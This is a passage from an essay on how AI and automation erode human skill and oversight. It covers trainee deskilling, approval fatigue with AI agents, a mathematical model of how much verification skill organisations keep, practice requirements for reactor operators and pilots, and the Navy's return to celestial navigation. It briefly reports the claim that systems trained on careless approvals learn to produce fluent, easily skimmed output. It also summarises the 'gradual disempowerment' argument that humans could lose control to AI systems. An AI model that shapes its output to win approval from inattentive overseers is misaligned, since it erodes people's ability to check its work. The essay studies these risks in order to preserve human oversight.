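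Supervisors may also fail to notice when trainees haven't learned a skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that records of practice can hide how much skill someone has, because people can use the same AI tool in different ways while learning. Tsim and colleagues give the example of a second-year hospital trainee whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain its reasoning when a senior doctor asked a single question. A senior doctor who had trained the same way as the trainee might not have thought to ask it.

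All these results concern how well people think they perform. A trainee who overrates her diagnoses may still know that AI suggested them, just as the German loan consultants knew that software made their decisions. She is more likely to overlook the smaller decisions inside a suggestion. If the AI lists four causes of chest pain, she may feel she is making the diagnosis when she picks one, and not realise that the AI has already ruled out a fifth. An experienced doctor might also miss the omission, but she has written such lists herself and knows that someone has to decide which causes to leave out.

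Participants in these experiments were not asked which decisions the AI had made for them, so it remains a guess that people who lost skill also failed to notice what they had delegated.

### When the checkers train the machine

AI agents may make it harder for newcomers to get practice. A programmer using a chatbot at least has to decide what to ask next. With an agent, much of her job may be to approve what it proposes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this work weakens the abilities it depends on. The agent produces plans, reasons and actions faster than a person can read them. It keeps asking for permission, and after a while she grants it without looking closely. She then gets less practice at gathering evidence and considering alternatives, so she is less able to judge the next request.

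They also suggest how the loss could pass from one cohort to the next. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system works well, and some use it to train the system further. If tired or unskilled people approve whatever sounds fluent, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Newcomers would then learn the job from a system shaped in part by their predecessors' carelessness, and would have even less reason to look closely.

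Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop but have not observed a complete one. Some of their evidence is also weak. They cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that it had only 54 participants and that other researchers have since published criticisms of its analysis. Better evidence comes from experienced developers, who often assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These developers learned to program by hand, so a lack of early practice can't explain their shortcuts.

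Many developers notice what is happening to their work. Mitchell and colleagues quote some who find it "stultifying" or complain of having to "babysit the outputs". People who have written their own code can compare that with approving an agent's code. Someone who has only ever done the approving might find it just as boring without thinking that anything had been taken from her.

One objection is that none of this will matter if AI systems become reliable enough to need no overseer. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's approval cannot produce them if the people approving have stopped paying attention. The objection still raises a fair point about values, because if a machine were that reliable, fewer people might want to keep the human-authority norm, whatever they remembered.

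### Are there fewer trainees to ask?

Employers may also respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records to track employment after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By mid-2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the exposed occupations had held steady or grown.

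AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, which partly addresses this problem. But a firm that needs to save money usually stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, so young people suffer first even when AI is not the cause. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the expected shift of workers from doing tasks to checking AI's work has so far barely shown up in labour-market data.

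Even so, AI could plausibly reduce junior hiring. *Managing the Human Fallback* draws on the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that firms will not pay for training that is useful everywhere, because trained workers can take their skills to another employer. Trainees instead pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn. This arrangement works as long as their routine work is worth something to the firm. If AI can do that work more cheaply, each firm has less reason to hire trainees, even though all firms will want experienced people later.

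A missing cohort has a different effect from one that trained with AI. Suppose the imaginary bank with 100 hand-trained staff loses 5% of them a year and hires nobody for ten years. About 60 remain, and 80% of them still think a person should make lending decisions, so a staff survey would show no decline in support for the norm. If the bank then fills the 40 empty posts with automation-trained recruits, 40% of whom support the norm, average support falls to 64%. Ten years of ordinary turnover would have lowered support to the same level, but gradually. The recruits would also arrive together, with fewer than two veterans each to learn from.

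Trainees can also be present without getting any practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes how this happened when hospitals adopted surgical robots. The expert surgeon could control the operation from the console and needed less help from the trainee, so the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. A hospital could not have detected this by counting its trainees. Some trainees found their own ways to learn.

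### Skills that nobody misses

AI may also give trainees more practice. Nan Liu, one of Ke's co-authors, told Cottingham that AI can show students far more cases than any single hospital could and give them instant feedback. A fourth-year student in New York had used AI to practise interviewing psychiatric patients before meeting any. Natali (2025) notes that AI tutors and decision aids can build clinical judgement when their designers intend them to. A trainee who has worked through 500 simulated cases of chest pain, writing her own list each time, might have a better reference point than a doctor who learned only from the patients who happened to come in.

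Not every skill is worth having. In *Neverskilling*, Grover is certain that doctors who have only known AI will fail to develop some abilities, but is more interested in which ones. Tsim and colleagues see no harm in letting AI format a hospital discharge summary if the trainee has already mastered the task, but think it would be harmful to hand over the reasoning in the summary. They also warn that routine work such as writing notes and reviewing results teaches more than it seems to, and it is the easiest work to hand over.

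Calculators are the usual precedent for handing mental work to a tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. It also suggests that AI might be different, because earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can compose an argument or a diagnosis. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* raises a similar concern that AI is moving into judgement and interpretation.

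The calculator precedent also has a limit that applies regardless of what AI can do. Schools adapted to calculators in ways that preserved students' core mathematical skills, and pupils who can add already know what the calculator is doing for them. Their success suggests that people can safely use a machine once they have learned the basics, but it provides little evidence about people who had the machine from the start.

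## When is human practice worth keeping, and what keeps it alive?

Some practice at work that a machine already does is not worth the time it takes. An employer who wants to keep loan officers, accountants or navigators in practice has to set aside time every month for as long as the machine is in use, whereas a school that teaches pupils to add before they use calculators gives up only some lessons.

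### The case for letting it go

The machine may make better decisions than people. AccComp made hardly any errors in its reports while it used FAMSyst, and Main Finance blamed its high default rate on consultants' personal judgement. Such judgement can also favour applicants who resemble the person deciding, so a bank that restored it might bring back old prejudices.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain why losing a skill can be harmless. They consider someone disempowered if their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A sailor who can no longer find her position from the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and can go where she wants. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that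 judgement.

Letting a human practice go can also have benefits. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. They want researchers to ask what the AI is replacing, and for whom.

The GPS example is persuasive partly because a ship's position is a fact, and the sailor still chooses her destination. Lending is less clear-cut. Data on defaults could not settle whether it was fair for CleverLoan to refuse every recent arrival in Germany because some had defaulted. A consultant who has never weighed such a case may not realise that somebody had to decide whether it was fair.

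A machine can also decide each case better and still make the overall result worse. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research on "algorithmic monoculture", the risk that society loses out when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if it makes each of them more accurate. If every bank in a town uses the same software, an applicant it wrongly refuses can't get a loan from any of them, whereas loan officers at different banks would probably not all make the same mistake.

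People's satisfaction with the arrangement doesn't prove much either. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users approved of those with a moderate or severe potential more often than average. Some people who sent messages that the AI had written for them later regretted it. The rates of potential disempowerment were highest in personal matters such as relationships, which are very different from loan applications.

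### Many small handovers

Even a sensible delegation may need revising when the law, the firm's customers or its software change. To review it, someone has to know that the firm had a choice and what the alternatives were. A delegation that grew out of habit has no memo, start date or approving manager. To reverse a delegation, the firm also needs people who can do the work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep them reasonably content, and a soldier can refuse an order. If AI does the work instead, people lose the influence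 that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases may count for less too.

This can happen without any AI seizing power. Each firm hands over decisions because a competitor with less human oversight would be faster and cheaper. Firms and workers also stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to take it over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour. Kulveit and colleagues think many such shifts could add up to a permanent loss of human control over the future, and possibly to extinction.

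They concede that life might improve in many ways meanwhile, with rapid growth, less crime and more efficient public services. Prosperity could hide the loss of influence, which would also be hard to measure because people have no outside reference point for how well these systems serve them. Nobody has yet seen an economy that can do without people, so it is hard to tell how much of their influence comes from being needed. The recruit has almost the reverse problem, because she has never seen people make the decision.

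Kulveit and colleagues argue from plausible steps rather than measurements, and forgetting plays little part in their argument. Competition could push a firm to delegate even if every employee remembered the old way perfectly. Memory should matter more when a firm wants to reverse a delegation, but AccComp and the Chinese lender both managed that, apparently in part by hiring people who had learned the work elsewhere. The lender could also see that the AI was holding back its growth. It would not have had that warning if the AI had only refused a few hundred people who would have repaid.

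Forgetting a skill therefore seems fairly harmless when failures soon show up in figures that somebody watches and other organisations still have the skill. It is more dangerous when mistakes stay hidden or a whole industry delegates the work at once.

### Skill, records and authority

People who want to keep a human involved may want someone who can still do the work, someone who knows how people used to do it, or someone with the power to overrule the machine. An organisation can keep one without the others. Main Finance, for example, still had skilled consultants after it took away their authority.

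Keeping the skill lets people take over when the machine fails. A record helps recruits see that there is a decision to make, and they can learn from the authority attached to a post that a person is supposed to make it. Records and authority usually cost a firm much less than skill, because the firm can write down its old methods once and name someone who may switch the software off.

But people who have authority without skill can have little real control. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that supervision can become a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the options and the default choice, and the supervisor has no time to question them. Kulveit and colleagues support rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value is lost by following such a rule, the more reason firms have to evade it.

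### Why a better checker can leave people less able to check

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use a mathematical model to examine how much skill an organisation will choose to keep (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026). In their model, staff look for errors with the help of an automatic checker that sometimes breaks down.

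In the model, evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error comes from basic checks, the skill of trained staff and the automatic checker. These contributions add up:

total evidence = basic checks + human skill + automatic checker

Gan and Gan measure the total as the square of d′ ("d-prime"), a standard index of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work. If the organisation accepts wrongly flagging 5% of sound work, the share of errors it catches is

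detection = Φ(√total evidence − 1.645)

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below the number in brackets. In their illustration, basic checks contribute 0.25, a weak checker 2.25 and a strong one 16.

If the organisation gave one unit of skill to staff who had none, detection would rise from 13% to 30% without a checker, from about 47% to 59% with the weak checker, and from 99.1% to only 99.4% with the strong one. The better the checker is, the less difference human skill makes while the checker is working, but skill still makes a large difference when the checker fails.

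Skill also costs money to maintain. In the illustration, it fades by 15% each period unless practice or training replaces it. The checker is out of action a fifth of the time, mostly in long breakdowns, and when working it has a 3% chance of failing in the next period. The managers know all this, bear the full harm of every missed error, and choose the amount of practice and training that minimises total expected cost.

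| Automatic checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

The breakdown in the table comes after a long stretch without one, when the staff are least skilled. Managers with the strong checker then start rebuilding their staff's skills, and after ten periods detection is only about 6 points lower than with the weak checker.

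Over the long run, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. The organisation with the strong checker does worse only during breakdowns, when it misses 41.3% rather than 23.0%. Bainbridge's problem can therefore arise from a sensible calculation by managers who are not complacent and have forgotten nothing. The problem gets worse if other people bear most of the harm. Managers with the medium checker who bore only 30% of the harm would keep so little skill that detection at the start of a breakdown would be 23% instead of 50%.

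### Retraining takes too long

Managers might plan to retrain people once the checker fails. Gan and Gan give a simple example of why that may be too late. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training for four periods. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To have enough skill throughout, they must start with

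1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The organisation therefore needs 37% more skill in reserve than the work requires. It needs less if some training is already under way, or if staff regain skill by working without the checker.

Turnover increases the reserve needed, because people who leave take their skill with them, as AccComp's one trained key user did. If departing staff also took 5% of the skill each period, and their replacements brought none, only 85.5% would remain after each period, and the starting level would have to be about 1.6.

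### The cost of a minimum standard

A regulator could require the organisation to keep enough skill to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down. In the illustration, this rule would add no cost with the weak or medium checker, because managers would already keep that much skill. With the strong checker, it would raise costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period in the model's units. The organisation would still be better off than with the medium checker, where its costs would be 1.203 per period.

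Besides keeping staff skilled, the organisation could install a second checker, delay decisions or suspend the service until the first checker works again. It could also flag more work as suspect. If it accepted that 20% of sound work would be wrongly flagged during a breakdown, staff used to the strong checker would catch 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%.

Gan and Gan chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data. They assume that people and the checker supply independent evidence, that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that staff know when it has failed. If interpreting the checker's output took expertise, a better checker could instead make skill more valuable. The model also leaves out people's tendency to defer to a machine, and it covers finding errors rather than who should have the final say. Gan and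 Gan suggest testing the mechanism by introducing a checker to teams in random order and regularly testing their staff without it.

### Practice floors

Organisations have several ways of keeping practice alive as staff change, and each protects against different losses.

| Method | Skill | Awareness that there is a decision | Belief that a person should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice floor | Yes, if the required work is hands-on | Yes, for the tasks it covers | Possibly, if the worker is in charge |
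| Simulator | Yes, for the cases it includes | Yes | Little |
| Periods without the machine | Yes | Yes, even for steps nobody knew about | Possibly |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Probably | Yes, for the question asked | Possibly |
| Written records | Only if people practise from them | Yes, if people read them | Only if they also set out who may overrule the machine |

A *practice floor* is a rule requiring a minimum amount of recent hands-on work to stay qualified. US reactor operators have had one for decades. *Conditions of licenses*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires operators at nuclear power plants to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning.

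An operator could spend most of those shifts watching a plant run steadily, but the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987) also requires hands-on practice and an operating test every year. Each year's practice includes starting up and shutting down the reactor, controlling steam generators by hand, and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. A shift counts only if the operator holds a post on the crew and is responsible for its duties. Recruits therefore get regular experience of being in charge, which could support the human-authority norm as well as their skills.

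The rule for airline pilots is narrower. Under the eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule does not require pilots to fly by hand, but the eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, which covers smaller carriers, requires the captain to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Neither rule would give pilots much practice at navigating without a computer, the skill that Casner's experienced pilots had lost.

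Evidence that minimum practice requirements work is mostly indirect. Pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand in simulator tests, but Gan and Gan note that no existing evidence isolates how a change in practice affects later unaided performance. A requirement does at least produce a record of who has practised. The FAA only encouraged hand-flying in 2013, and afterwards could not tell whether pilots were doing more of it.

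The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has relaxed its minimum practice requirements for operators at some new reactors. Its commissioners approved a new licensing route on 26 March 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the lighter operator rules apply to certain plants, such as those that do not rely on people for core safety functions. Under the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, these plants design their own programmes to keep operators proficient and need not require a fixed number of shifts. Operators must still train at the controls of the plant or a simulator and pass periodic examinations.

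This approach ties the amount of practice to how much safety depends on people. Gan and Gan's reasoning supports it, since an organisation needs little human skill in reserve if something else will protect it in time. But operators with less practice may be slower to notice when that other protection has failed.

Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations could adapt the older reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the share of errors staff need to catch instead of on hours. An employer could test staff by planting known errors among sound work. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could show that a team had only a third of the skill it needed, but it could not reliably detect the skill lost from one period to the next.

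### Simulators and days without the machine

Simulators let people practise emergencies that nobody would cause on purpose. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did. But everyday work may include unusual cases that the simulator's designers did not anticipate, so employers have to check that the skills carry over to the job. A simulator can also give recruits trained with automation a reference point, because they make the decision themselves and see what follows, but it does not give them any authority once they are back at work.

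Staff can instead do some of their real work without the machine. Arneson (2015) reports in *Charting a New Course* that the US Naval Academy's sailing team does this in a race to Bermuda, using GPS only until they are 50 miles offshore and then navigating by the stars. A bank could have its officers decide a few small loan applications each month without seeing the software's assessment.

Unlike a simulator, real work can expose a step that nobody knew the machine was doing. AccComp discovered one this way by accident. If its accountants had prepared one client's annual report by hand in 2012 and compared it with FAMSyst's version, they would probably have noticed that theirs lacked the allocations while the program could still make them. AccComp is only one case, though, and its clients suffered from the errors. A planned exercise is safer if the machine also does the work and someone compares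 the results before the customer sees them.

### Judging before the machine does

A less disruptive method is to have workers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Warning them to be careful may not be enough. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that even experts follow incorrect automated advice, and that training and instructions had not prevented this. Gan and Gan also cite a 2021 paper in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think for themselves, can reduce over-reliance on AI.

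A worker who judges each case before seeing the machine's answer gets practice on every case, and each disagreement reminds her that there was something to decide. But she practices only the question she is asked. A doctor who writes her own list of possible causes may notice one the AI left out, but a loan officer who records only "yes" or "no" will not find out which debts the software counted. The loan officer may also write down the first answer that comes to mind if she knows the machine's answer will prevail, as it would at Main Finance. A short experiment cannot show whether the habit would preserve skill over a career, or whether workers would keep it up.

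### Written records

Records can outlast everyone who remembers the old way. AccComp's accountants used old client files to relearn their work, and access to past counts may help explain why managers of British nature reserves showed little sign of a shifting baseline. A useful record of lending would include difficult cases, the reasons for each decision and what happened afterwards. It would also include the officers' mistakes, so that recruits could judge whether the old way was worth bringing back. The most useful document for reviewing the delegation itself might be a note of who approved it, why, and what would justify changing it.

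A firm needs to make this record early. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that researchers may no longer be able to find human behaviour that AI has not influenced. Their concern is the data used to train future AI systems, but employers face the same problem. After ten years of automated lending, a lender cannot observe how its officers make decisions without AI if none of them still do so.

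Staff may not open old records until they know that something is missing, as at AccComp, and experts asked to write down what they do may leave gaps. Organisations also do not always keep records long enough. US nuclear plants have to keep an operator's training and test records only until the operator's licence is renewed, normally after six years. This is long enough to check the individual operator, but too short to inform the next generation.

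### How the US Navy brought back the stars

The US Navy dropped celestial navigation and later restored it. In this method, a sailor uses a sextant to measure the angles of the sun or stars above the horizon, then works out the ship's position from them. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, while GPS could locate a ship to within feet by 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015).

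The Naval Academy had taught celestial navigation for more than a century when it cut the course in 1998, after a curriculum review and consultation with ship commanders. Students were relieved, but older sailors objected and the decision made national news. This delegation was explicit and public. Ocean Navigator reports that in 2006 the Navy removed celestial navigation from the core skills it required at sea. Arneson gives 2006 as the year the Academy itself stopped teaching it, so some instruction may have continued after the full course ended.

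Training in celestial navigation resumed for ships' officer navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy began teaching it again in 2015. The Academy was mainly concerned that a cyberattack could disable GPS and leave ships with no backup. According to Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats*, a military exercise had already exposed serious cyber vulnerabilities in 1997, a year before the Academy cut the course.

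The Navy revived celestial navigation because it recognised a risk, and veterans' memories do not seem to have driven the decision. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, had founded an organisation in the early 1980s to keep the skill alive. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," Carraway told the Los Angeles Times.

The Naval Academy's revival of celestial navigation was easier because the skill had survived elsewhere. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy, which still had its old sextants. If all the academies had stopped for 50 years, the Navy might have had textbooks and instruments but nobody who could correct a student's mistakes. That was a real possibility, since the Coast Guard Academy also dropped the subject from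 2005 to 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

The Navy brought back much less than it had cut. The new classroom teaching lasted three hours, with homework and tests, although nearly 600 students also got some practice on summer cruises. Neither Arneson nor the Los Angeles Times reports how accurately graduates could find a ship's position. Officers kept deciding where the ship should go, whichever method they used to find its position, so the human-authority norm was never in question.

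The Navy also put celestial navigation back in its manual of skills officers must have. Arneson describes this as making it an "enduring requirement", but the Navy had dropped the same requirement in 2006.
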